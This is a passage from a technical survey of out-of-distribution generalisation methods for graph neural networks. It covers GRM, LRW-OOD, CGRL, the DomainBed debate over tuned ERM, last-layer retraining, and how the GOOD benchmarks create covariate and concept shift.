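| Cora, GAT | 91.1 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
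| Citeseer, GAT | 82.6 | 95.3 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| PubMed, GAT | 84.8 | 89.9 | 94.0 | 95.0 |

With the GCN backbone, CaNet also raised ID accuracy, by as much as nine points on Citeseer. Dropping a spurious feature should not raise ID accuracy, because the feature is useful on ID data. Part of the gain probably comes from the architecture, which has several experts and separate weights for a node's own representation. With GAT, ID accuracy rose by at most about one point while OOD accuracy rose by 5 to 13 points, so those results are better evidence that CaNet relies less on spurious features.

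### SRGNN and three later proposals

SRGNN (shift-robust graph neural network, 2021) addresses a narrower problem, in which the labelled nodes are not representative of the nodes to be classified. According to *Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), it adds a regularisation term and reduces the difference between the representations of training and test nodes. It needs no environment labels but does need the test nodes' features and edges during training. It is closer to Deep CORAL than to EERM and should share the weaknesses of alignment.

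**GRM.** Some methods select an invariant part of a graph by keeping some nodes and edges and discarding the rest. *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cannot separate invariant from spurious information, because a single node can carry both. Its method, generative risk minimisation (GRM), instead generates a new version of each ego-graph. The new version keeps all the nodes but gives them new features, and it replaces the edges with weights between 0 and 1.

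The generator is a variational graph autoencoder. For each node, two graph neural networks output the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the generator samples a list of numbers z. A linear function of z gives the node's new features, and the weight of an edge depends on how well the z of its two endpoints match. Training combines three losses:

- a classification loss on the generated graph;
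- a regularisation loss, which keeps z close to a standard normal distribution and the edge weights close to a chosen value;
- an invariance loss, the distance between a node's z and an average representation of influential nodes nearby.

The invariance loss is meant to make z less sensitive to the environment. But if nearby nodes all share a spurious feature, their average also contains it, so a node can keep the feature without increasing this loss. In Wang and colleagues' ablation tests, removing the invariance loss generally reduced performance more than removing either the regularisation loss or the random sampling. This shows the loss is useful, though it could help by smoothing the representations rather than removing spurious features.

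GRM's reported average scores were higher than ERM's on all six node datasets tested. The gain was 13 points on Cora with artificial spurious features and 26 points on Elliptic, where EERM was only 0.3 points better than ERM in the same experiments. In a further test on Cora, the accuracy of every method, including GRM, fell sharply when the proportion of spurious features rose from 0 to 0.1.

**LRW-OOD.** Sun and colleagues argue that a graph's structure need not be invariant either. In their example, the other fields citing mathematics papers were mainly physics and biology in the 1990s, but AI may cite them more in the 2020s. The same pattern of citations can therefore indicate different subjects at different times. Their method, LRW-OOD, looks for invariance in random walks, which are paths from node to node along the edges. A graph neural network first computes a representation of each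 node, and the walk is more likely to move to a neighbour whose representation is similar. A second network then combines the representations along each path into one.

Two losses train this walk encoder. One increases the estimated mutual information between the path representations and the labels, and the other is a risk-extrapolation loss meant to make the representations invariant. An ordinary GCN or GAT then uses these representations for classification. Spurious features can influence the walks because the similarities depend on node features. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that similarity alone is unreliable for this reason, so any protection against spurious features has to come from the losses. They report an average improvement of 3.87% over the strongest competing methods on seven datasets.

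**CGRL.** *CGRL* (causal-guided representation learning, March 2026) neither uses nor generates environment labels. Like CaNet, it has several message-passing branches and learns how much to weight each branch for each node. It adds three terms to the classification loss. One pulls nodes of the same class together, one pushes nodes of different classes at least a set distance apart, and one reconstructs the ego-graph from the learned representation. The method is motivated by "Info-Jitter", the paper's name for fluctuations during training in the mutual information between representations and labels under distribution shift. These fluctuations were usually smaller with CGRL than with ERM.

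However, classes can be compact and well separated without relying on invariant features. In the training data of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 85% of images on average, and shape in 75%. If both are coded as +1 or −1, the mean squared distance between two images of the same class is 1.02 when the representation contains only colour and 1.50 when it contains only shape. Images of different classes are also further apart by colour, at 2.98 compared with 2.50. Both of CGRL's class terms would therefore favour colour, the spurious feature. Something else may explain CGRL's results, such as the branches or the reconstruction term.

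### Whether invariant features can be found without environment labels

The training data may not contain enough information for any of these methods to tell invariant features from spurious ones. Suppose a and b are binary features that each predict a binary label, with errors that are independent within each environment. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each feature matches the label.

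| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, feature a | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Case 1, feature b | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Case 2, feature a | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Case 2, feature b | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Feature b is spurious in case 1, and feature a is spurious in case 2. But if the environments are of equal size, the two cases have identical pooled data, in which each feature is wrong in 20% of examples and both are wrong in 4%. Without environment labels, a training method cannot drop b in case 1 and a in case 2, because it receives the same data in both. More data would not help, and neither would generating new environments, since the generator learns from the same pooled data.

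Yong Lin and co-authors made this objection in the 2022 paper that introduced ZIN, a method that infers the environments from additional information, such as when or where each example was collected. If environment 1 in the table contains the older papers, splitting the data by year shows that one feature's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 70% while the other's stays at 80%.

ZIN's guarantee requires that the additional information reveal a change in the link between each spurious feature and the label, and that it not help predict the label once the invariant features are known. Publication year could violate the second condition if a subject becomes more popular for reasons that the invariant features do not capture. The link between the invariant features and the label would then also seem to change over time.

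A graph's edges might provide this kind of information. If papers mostly cite others from their own environment, clusters in the citation network would reveal the environments. But papers also tend to cite others on the same subject, so the clusters may follow the labels instead. Inferring environments from the clusters therefore requires an assumption about which of the two they represent.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their EERM paper that the problem is impossible to solve without prior knowledge or structural assumptions. Their heterogeneity assumption, that spurious features change between environments, is not enough because a single graph does not show which features those are. EERM also relies on the assumption that edge edits imitate the real changes. CaNet relies instead on its causal diagram and the assumption that its pseudo-environments capture the confounder.

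Yongqiang Chen and co-authors applied the objection to artificial graph environments in their 2023 paper *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* They conclude that generating environments cannot guarantee invariance without further assumptions, and they propose two. The first is that the link between the spurious part of a graph and the label varies enough in the training data. The second is that this link is consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, than the link between the invariant part and the label. Their method, GALA, uses an assistant network that is sensitive to the spurious part and separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. These groups resemble those that EIIL and SCILL infer from a network's predictions, and GALA likewise fails if the assistant relies on the invariant part instead.

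Chen and co-authors study whole-graph classification, where each example is a separate graph with a single label, such as a molecule. Their impossibility argument also applies to nodes, because the example with features a and b does not involve edges. Empirical results are harder to apply to nodes, because ego-graphs share neighbours and separate molecules do not. Wang and colleagues also tested GRM on four whole-graph datasets, where it beat GALA by at most about half a point. For those tests they had to change how GRM represents the environment, because the relevant information lies in other graphs rather than in nearby nodes.

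## The case for ordinary training, well tuned

On ogbn-arxiv, changing the network while still training with ERM raised accuracy by more than EERM did. Sceptics see the same pattern across the field. They argue that new methods often come with a better architecture, more careful tuning or a more generous rule for choosing the final network, and that their advantage mostly disappears when ERM gets the same benefits.

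### DomainBed

The best-known evidence comes from images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the suite in which IRM and VREx did no better than ERM on Colored MNIST. Its first release contained nine algorithms and seven datasets, each made up of several domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the others.

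Every algorithm used the same network and data augmentation on a given dataset, and had 20 random combinations of settings per test domain. They ran the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that the error bars would include luck in the search. This took 45,900 networks. They compared three rules for choosing among the 20:

- **Training-domain validation:** choose the network with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
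- **Leave-one-domain-out:** for each combination of settings, train networks that each omit one training domain, and test each on the domain it omitted. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation:** choose the network with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test domain.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven datasets, for six of the algorithms.

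| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |

None of the nine algorithms beat ERM by more than one point under any model-selection rule. With training-domain validation, ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, in one case, more training data.

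### Choosing a network without the test data

IRM led ERM only under test-domain validation, and only because of Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM trailed by about 1.8 points on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid way to benchmark. In the worked example, VREx at v = 25 has an error of 1.00 with λ = 1000 and 3.33 with λ = 0, so anyone with data from that environment would choose the large λ. But they would then have learned that x2 is unreliable from the test data, whereas the penalty was meant to make the model learn this from the training environments. The result would therefore not support a claim about unseen environments.

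A method can also win by luck under this rule. Suppose a penalty has no effect on average accuracy but makes accuracy vary more between settings, with a standard deviation of 2 points compared with 1 for ERM. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the best of 20 networks is on average 3.7 points above the mean with the penalty and 1.9 points above it with ERM, so the penalty would appear almost 2 points better.

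Training-domain validation has the opposite bias. In the worked example it favours the ERM solution, so it would choose λ = 0 and turn VREx into ERM. Leave-one-domain-out validation would not help there either, because with two training environments each trial network trains on only one, and the VREx penalty is then zero for every λ. DomainBed's results therefore partly reflect the selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz respond that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. That is reasonable, since anyone using VREx has to pick λ.

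*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends test-domain validation as the more realistic rule, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least some data from the target domain. That is plausible, but someone with labelled target data could also train on it, so a fair comparison would include ERM trained on that data.

### Later comparisons

Later studies have mostly supported the sceptics, although their protocols vary. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 83.5% for CORAL. SAGM, which seeks flat minima of the loss, has 86.4%, 2.6 points above ERM. But DomainBed's first release had already reported 85.7% for ERM on the same dataset, so differences between ERM baselines can be nearly as large as the gains reported for new methods.

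Some positive results also rest on weaker protocols. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method beats ERM on all the real image datasets in DomainBed, but it chose the networks by validating on the test domain. *Moment Alignment* searched only five combinations of settings per algorithm instead of 20. It defends this on the grounds that the limit applied to every algorithm, but a small search may hurt methods with more settings to tune.

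Some recent studies evaluate methods more strictly. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses one configuration for all datasets because extensive tuning may bias comparisons. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) reruns DomainBed's ERM instead of copying published scores, and chooses checkpoints without using target data. Outside image data, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) warns that preprocessing, architecture, tuning and checkpoint choice can all substantially change the results.

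Node classification has a similar case. Wu and colleagues reported that EERM beat ERM by an average of 9.6% on Elliptic with GraphSAGE. *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* used the same data splits and network, but ERM had the higher F1 score in seven of nine test periods and averaged 75.1%, compared with 72.9% for EERM.

### Features that ERM has already learned

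ERM may do well because it learns the invariant features anyway. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that when ERM fails, it is often because the last layer gives the spurious features too much weight.

They trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

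| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained only on grey-background images. All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, so they may have had useful bird features from the start. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

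One of these, Dominoes, places an easy, spurious image above a harder image that determines the label. When the two always matched in training, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A logistic regression on the network's representations still recovered the harder feature well when it was a digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. DFR matched or outperformed the leading methods on standard benchmarks with a fraction of the computation. Refitting on held-out data worked significantly better than reusing the training data.

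DFR can only reweight features that the last hidden layer keeps separate. If that layer in the worked example contains x1 and x2, refitting on data where x2 is unrelated to both x1 and the label gives the weights (1, 0). If it contains only the combination (2/3)·x1 + (1/3)·x2, refitting can rescale the combination but cannot remove x2. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the assumption that ERM learns the features well and independently as the main argument behind DFR. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. Retraining on selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

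DFR also needs a group-balanced set, so someone must know the spurious feature and label it for at least a few examples. A training set as small as Cora's may have too few nodes that break the spurious correlation to build such a set.

*Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* provides some indirect evidence from node classification. One of its methods, Dual-Space Retrieval, classifies nodes without a trained last layer. On ogbn-arxiv, it compares each test paper's representation with the average representation of each training class. It does this with two networks, one trained with labels and one without, but here it weights the first at 1 and the second at only 0.01. Almost all of the result therefore comes from representations learned by ordinary training.

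With GraphSAGE, accuracy was 0.9 to 4.8 points above ERM's in the three test periods, and 9 to 19 points above when the method also averaged each paper's representation with those of its neighbours. The original last layer was therefore far from the best use of those representations. The popularity of subjects changed over the years, and class averages do not depend on how common each subject was in training. This is a more likely explanation for the gains than the network having stopped using spurious features, because the class averages come from training papers and include those features too.

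### Mixup, flat minima and self-supervision

Some researchers keep the average loss and change other parts of training. Mixup, for example, trains on blends of two examples, a and b. It draws a weight m between 0 and 1 and computes m·a + (1 − m)·b for both the inputs and the labels. DomainBed's version takes a and b from different domains. A blend of two nodes has no neighbourhood of its own, so one graph version combines the blend with each node's neighbours separately in every layer, then blends the two results. Gui and colleagues compare Mixup with other methods on graphs.

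In DomainBed, Mixup averaged 67.1% to ERM's 67.0%. The worked example may explain why the difference is so small. If m is as likely to be near 0 as near 1, blending examples from the two environments multiplies the average variances of x1, n1, n2 and e by the same factor, so the best weights are still ERM's (2/3, 1/3). Any benefit would have to come from effects on non-linear networks, such as smoother predictions between training examples.

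Sharpness-aware minimisation changes which low-loss solution training finds. With w for the network's weights, it minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of w:

minimise, over w, the maximum of L(w + δ) over all δ of length at most ρ

A flat minimum is a solution where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, apply this idea to representations instead of weights. They define an example's robust radius as the furthest its representation can move in any direction without changing the predicted class. As training continued, this radius shrank, and test accuracy peaked and then declined.

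Their method, E2A, has three stages:

1. Train a graph neural network with ERM, and train a variational autoencoder to generate similar representations for each class.
2. Change the generated representations step by step to make the classifier less confident about them.
3. Fine-tune the network to classify the changed representations correctly and with normal confidence.

E2A had the best score on 12 of 13 dataset splits, with gains over ERM of up to 24.5%. All 13 involve classifying whole graphs, so the result may not carry over to nodes. A larger radius also protects against small changes rather than reversed correlations. Suppose shape and colour, each coded as +1 or −1, agree on an example. A linear classifier's decision boundary is at a distance of 1 from the example if it uses only shape, and 1.41 if it weights both equally. Seeking a larger radius therefore favours using colour as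 well as shape, even if colour is spurious.

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. GRACE trains it to give each node similar representations in two randomly altered copies of a graph, while DGI trains it to distinguish nodes of the real graph from nodes of a corrupted copy. *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* combines either method with ordinary supervised training in Co-Train, which has a separate encoder for each. A learned gate controls how much of each self-supervised feature is added to the supervised representation. The total loss includes both training objectives and a small term that keeps the two representations similar.

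The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over the test periods or regions. The metric is F1 for Elliptic, ROC-AUC for Twitch and accuracy for ogbn-arxiv. GCNII is a deeper variant of the GCN.

| Dataset and backbone | ERM | EERM | Co-Train with DGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic, GraphSAGE | 75.1 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| Elliptic, GCNII | 65.9 | 58.6 | 79.1 |
| Twitch, GCN | 51.9 | 53.2 | 60.7 |
| Twitch, GCNII | 59.4 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
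| ogbn-arxiv, GraphSAGE | 40.1 | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| ogbn-arxiv, GAT | 40.5 | 47.8 | 48.1 |

Co-Train has the highest average in every row, though only narrowly in the last. The paper says Co-Train beats all baselines in every period with GAT, but its figures for 2018–2020 are 45.5% for EERM and 45.0% for Co-Train. DGI alone averaged only about 55% on Elliptic with GraphSAGE, so the gain there comes from combining the two encoders, though part of it could be due to the extra capacity of a second encoder.

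These results support the sceptics' claim that other changes can help more than artificial environments do, but the paper did not test IRM, VREx or GroupDRO. The results also do not show that Co-Train removes spurious features. A self-supervised network is trained without labels, so it cannot identify which features have a stable link to the labels.

### The reply: most of DomainBed has little to remove

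Invariance researchers reply that these datasets mostly do not test the problem their methods address. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably reveals nothing about how images map to labels. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of spurious correlations, makes the same objection. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) adds that in such benchmarks the domain's features, such as drawing style, do not correlate with the classes. If sketches are no more likely than photographs to show dogs, a network gains little by using style to predict "dog", so an invariance penalty has little to remove.

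Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measured this difference. For non-causal features z with densities p in training and q at test, they define:

diversity shift = ½·(the integral of |p(z) − q(z)| over values of z that occur in only one of the two)

correlation shift = ½·(the integral of √(p(z)·q(z))·(the sum over labels y of |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|) over values that occur in both)

Suppose red and green are equally common in both environments, but colour agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The diversity shift is then 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8. Ye and colleagues estimated both shifts from the features of a network trained to tell the environments apart. Diversity shift dominated in PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, three of the DomainBed datasets. Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA and NICO, a set of photographs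 of animals and vehicles.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent on the three datasets with correlation shift.

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| VREx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| GroupDRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| DANN | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 |
| CORAL | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 |

On Colored MNIST, ERM failed badly and IRM doubled its accuracy. But Ye and colleagues chose the Colored MNIST networks by test-domain validation, because they believed training-domain validation may be improper under strong spurious correlations. On the more realistic CelebA and NICO, no method beat ERM by a large margin. No method consistently beat ERM on both kinds of shift.

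ERM clearly fails under a strong spurious correlation. In a simulation like Colored MNIST, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made the colour match the label in 98% of training examples and 2% of test examples. ERM's test accuracy fell to 14%, while a predictor restricted to the shape stayed near 85%. However, that restriction was set in advance, whereas an invariance method has to find the right feature itself. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested such methods on clinical data with artificial spurious correlations. The methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was extreme, and even then did much worse than a model trained without the correlation.

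The dispute therefore depends heavily on which kind of shift a benchmark contains. Gui and colleagues complain that most earlier benchmarks include only one kind, and that those with both use only one per dataset. In GOOD, they create a covariate split and a concept split from the same feature of the same dataset, so a method's scores on the two are directly comparable.

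## How node benchmarks create feature shift, and whether it tests spurious correlation

For each node dataset in GOOD, Gui and colleagues choose one or two node properties, called domains, that they take to be irrelevant to the label, such as a paper's year of publication. From each domain they make a covariate split, a concept split and, for comparison, a random split with no shift. The five node datasets have seven domains in total, which gives 14 shifted splits. The seven covariate splits contain no spurious correlation by design, and its strength varies widely across the seven concept splits.

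### How GOOD splits a graph

To make a covariate split of a real graph, Gui and colleagues sort the nodes by domain and cut the sorted list into blocks, for example five blocks of 20% each. They use some blocks for training and others for validation and testing, so the test nodes have domain values that do not occur in training. The training blocks serve as the environments.

If the domain is independent of the label, as the design assumes, it does not help predict the label in any block. A network can still make errors on domain values that were absent from training, because training did not constrain its response to them, but there is no spurious correlation for it to learn. On the two measures from *OoD-Bench*, such a domain has a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0.

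In a concept split, the same domain values can occur in both training and test data, but their link to the label changes. The environments are called concepts, and each has its own probabilities for combinations of domain and label. Since real nodes can't be altered, Gui and colleagues go through the dataset once per concept and pick nodes at random with these probabilities. They skip nodes they have already picked and assign all remaining nodes to the last concept.

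Suppose a citation network has 1,000 papers, half short and half long by word count, and the labels fall into groups A and B. The training concept contains 90% of the short papers in A and 90% of the long papers in B, but only 10% of the short papers in B and the long papers in A. The test concept contains the rest.

| Papers | Whole dataset | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few words, group A | 250 | 225 | 25 |
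| Few words, group B | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| Many words, group A | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| Many words, group B | 250 | 225 | 25 |

The rule "few words means group A, many words means group B" is right for 90% of the training papers and 10% of the test papers. Creating this correlation did not require changing any papers. The real splits also include a validation concept.

In GOOD, Gui and colleagues divide the labels into a high and a low group, because setting a probability for every combination of domain and label is difficult with 70 classes, as in GOOD's version of Cora. This grouping makes the spurious correlation much less useful to a network. If the 70 classes were equally common, a blind guess would be right 1.4% of the time. A domain that indicates the correct group for 90% of papers would raise this only to 0.9/35, or 2.6%. The domain would help more if the other features left two classes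 from different groups equally likely, since it could change the odds from even to 90 to 10.

### The five node datasets

Gui and colleagues divide each shifted split into five sets: training, ID validation, ID test, OOD validation and OOD test. The table gives the total number of nodes and the number in the OOD test set.

| Dataset and domain | Nodes | What shifts | OOD test, covariate | OOD test, concept |
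|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, word count | 19,793 | Node features | 3,454 | 5,597 |
| Cora, degree | 19,793 | Structure | 3,781 | 5,686 |
| Arxiv, year | 169,343 | Both | 48,603 | 48,094 |
| Arxiv, degree | 169,343 | Structure | 20,604 | 51,380 |
| Twitch, language | 34,120 | Both | 6,297 | 7,925 |
| WebKB, university | 617 | Both | 126 | 109 |
| CBAS, colour | 700 | Node features | 70 | 140 |

GOOD's Cora is the full Cora citation network, about seven times the size of the version Kipf and Welling used. Its domain is either the number of selected words that occur in a paper or the paper's degree, meaning its number of citation links. GOOD's Arxiv is ogbn-arxiv, with either publication year or degree as the domain.

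In Twitch, the nodes are video game streamers, the features are the games they stream and the edges are friendships. The task is to predict whether a person streams mature content, and the domain is the person's language. WebKB contains university web pages linked by hyperlinks. Its features are the words on each page, its five labels are types of page, and its domain is the university. The covariate split has only 126 test pages, so each page accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

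Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, count year, language and university as feature-based domains, but graph structure also differs between these domains. They note that older papers in ogbn-arxiv have had more time to collect citations. Language and university likewise separate networks with their own patterns of friendships and links. A drop in accuracy on these splits therefore can't be attributed to node features alone.

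Year, language and university are not among the node features either. The network can only infer them from other inputs, which weakens the spurious correlation it can use. Suppose the publication period (early or late) matches the label group for 90% of training papers, but the network infers the period correctly only 60% of the time, whatever the label. Its guess then matches the label group for 0.9·0.6 + 0.1·0.4 = 58% of papers, so a split with a nominal correlation of 90% may offer a shortcut only slightly better than chance.

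The sizes of the sets suggest which environments GOOD uses for testing. In the standard Twitch data, the German, English and Spanish networks together have 21,272 users, as many as the training and ID sets of the covariate split combined. The OOD validation set has 6,551 users, the same number as the French network, and the OOD test set has 6,297, the same number as the Portuguese and Russian networks combined.

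The standard WebKB graphs have 183 pages each for Cornell and Texas and 251 for Wisconsin. In the covariate split, the training and ID sets total 366 pages and the two OOD sets total 251, so the OOD validation and test pages probably all come from Wisconsin. If so, choosing settings on the OOD validation set would mean using data from the test university, which is close to the test-domain validation that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject.

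### Colour in CBAS

CBAS is GOOD's clearest case of a spurious node feature. Its graph is a random base of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. A node's label is its position, either in the base or at the top, middle or bottom of a house. In the dataset from which CBAS derives, all nodes have the same features, so a network has to work out the label from the edges. Gui and colleagues instead give each node a colour, coded as four numbers, as its only feature. A network with the invariant solution would ignore colour and use only the structure.

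The colouring scheme is similar to that of GOOD-CMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits converted into graphs. In the covariate split of GOOD-CMNIST, the training digits have five colours, the validation digits a sixth and the test digits a seventh. In the concept split, each colour goes with one label for most training examples. This link between colour and label is weak in the validation set and absent in the test set.

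Suppose that 97% of training nodes in CBAS, which has four classes, have the colour of their class, while test nodes have one of the four colours at random. A rule that uses only colour is then right for 97% of training nodes and 25% of test nodes. If the classes were equally common, the correlation shift would be 0.72. Colour is a far stronger shortcut here than word count is for predicting a group of 35 classes, even though both splits count as concept shift.

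Structure alone probably predicts the label slightly better than colour does. On the version without a shift, a GCN trained with ERM classified 99.4% of nodes correctly, so ERM could in principle learn the invariant solution. But the network receives colour directly as an input, whereas it has to combine information from several nodes to recognise a house.

### Why the training concepts resemble one another

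In Colored MNIST, the spurious correlation is ten percentage points stronger in one training environment than in the other. It varies much less across GOOD's training concepts. In GOOD-Motif, a whole-graph dataset, the rates for the three concepts are 99%, 97% and 95%.

Gui and colleagues explain that mixing different correlations in the training set would weaken the spurious correlation overall. In the CBAS example, if colour matched the label for 97% of one half of the training nodes and was random for the other half, it would match for only 61% of all training nodes. Relying on colour would then improve ERM's training accuracy less, and the gap between ID and OOD accuracy would shrink, which conflicts with their design principle of creating a substantial gap, one of two they followed.

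Their other principle was that a model should have a chance of solving the task. They therefore want differences between the training environments to reflect the shift from training to test, so that a method can learn which correlation is unreliable. The two principles conflict, because making the training concepts more alike increases ERM's reliance on the spurious feature but leaves less evidence that the feature is unreliable.

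A small dataset can provide very little evidence that the correlation between colour and label differs across concepts. The concept split of CBAS has 140 training nodes. If it had three equal concepts with the rates from GOOD-Motif, each would contain about 47 nodes, and the expected numbers with the wrong colour would be 0.5, 1.4 and 2.3. The invariance penalty would then depend on a difference of fewer than two nodes between the highest and lowest concepts, which may help explain IRM's weak results on GOOD.

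### Whether publication year is irrelevant to the label

Gui and colleagues often justify a domain by saying what should matter, for example that a paper's popularity should not determine its class, or that a user's language should not bias the prediction about mature content. These are claims about causes, but a covariate split requires the stronger condition that the domain be statistically independent of the label. A paper's popularity can be correlated with its subject without causing it.

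Publication year almost certainly fails this requirement. Wu and colleagues give citation networks as an example where citations and subject areas change significantly over time, and Wang and colleagues make the same point about topics to motivate GRM. Suppose machine learning accounts for 20% of papers in the training period and 50% in the test period, and a certain phrase is twice as common in machine-learning papers as in others in both periods. A paper with this phrase then has a 33% chance of being about machine learning in the training period and a 67% chance in the test period.

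The probability of a label given the input has changed, so this "covariate" split also contains concept shift. Authors in each field still use the phrase exactly as before, so it is better to keep it and adjust the predictions for the new proportions of subjects. The usual definition would nonetheless count the phrase as spurious, because its link to the label differs between periods.

Degree has a similar problem if some fields attract more citations than others. Word count looks safer, and Gui and colleagues call it "purely irrelevant" to the label, but it could also correlate with the label if abstracts are longer in some fields. They concede that it may be hard to strictly separate irrelevant properties from those that correlate with the label. They think this does not affect the benchmark, because the splits contain large shifts either way.

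That defence works for someone who only wants to know which method is most accurate under a change of year, but less well for someone who wants to know why. A method might do better on the Arxiv year split because it ignores a spurious feature or because it handles new proportions of subjects better, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Test nodes in the training graph

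Gui and colleagues use masks and keep each real graph whole, so the test nodes appear to stay in the graph during training, which makes the setting transductive.

This matters most for Arxiv. If messages pass in both directions along a citation, the representation of a 2015 paper can include the words of a 2019 paper that cites it. The network then trains with some information from the test period, which a network trained in 2017 and used in 2019 would not have. Wu and colleagues avoid this in their experiments on ogbn-arxiv by excluding test papers from the training graph. They also train only on papers from before 2011, so their accuracies are not comparable with those from GOOD.

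The covariate splits of Twitch and WebKB should separate training and test nodes more cleanly. If each language or university forms its own network, no edge connects a training node to a test node, so message passing cannot mix their features. The concept splits lack this advantage because they select individual nodes from within each network.

In a concept split, an OOD test node can have neighbours from sets that follow the training correlation. In the word-count split of Cora, 52% of papers belong to the training set or the two ID sets, which all have the same correlation, and 28% belong to the OOD test set. If citations were independent of the split, about half of an OOD test paper's neighbours would come from the sets with the training correlation.

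The same mixing could make the colour in CBAS look less harmful than it is. The node at the top of a house has two neighbours, both in the middle. In the concept split, 60% of all nodes are in the training set or an ID set. If the assignment is random, at least one of the two neighbours is in one of these sets 84% of the time, and that neighbour usually has the colour of its class. A network that identifies the top of a house by its neighbours' colours could therefore still classify many test nodes correctly, but it would fail on a new graph where all the colours were random.

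### Datasets with generated spurious features

Researchers who propose new methods often generate the spurious features themselves, so that they know the role of each feature. For Cora and Amazon-Photo, Wu and colleagues used one random network to assign each node one of ten labels and another to generate the spurious features. They made ten versions of each graph, one per environment number, and used one for training, one for validation and eight for testing.

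This design isolates feature shift much better than a change of year does, because the edges and the original features can stay the same.

However, it has only one training environment, so it cannot test IRM, VREx, GroupDRO or DANN. The rate at which the spurious features agree with the label is also unstated, because a random network determines the link between them. A reader can't tell whether that rate is closer to 60% or 99%, or how it compares with the rate in a real graph.

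The invariant part of the task may also be unusually easy. In the main experiments, one two-layer GCN generates the labels and another learns to predict them, so the trained network can represent the correct rule. If the ten versions also share their labels, as the procedure suggests, a network could pass the test by memorising each node's label from its original features, even if it couldn't classify a new node. Wu and colleagues partly address the first concern by generating data with other architectures, including GAT, and EERM still outperforms ERM on this data.

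The same procedure gives different results on different graphs. Accuracy varied less on Amazon-Photo than on Cora, both between runs and between test graphs. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because neighbours' features are informative in Cora but add little in Amazon-Photo. A network that depends more on message passing mixes invariant and spurious features from many nodes, which makes them harder to tell apart.

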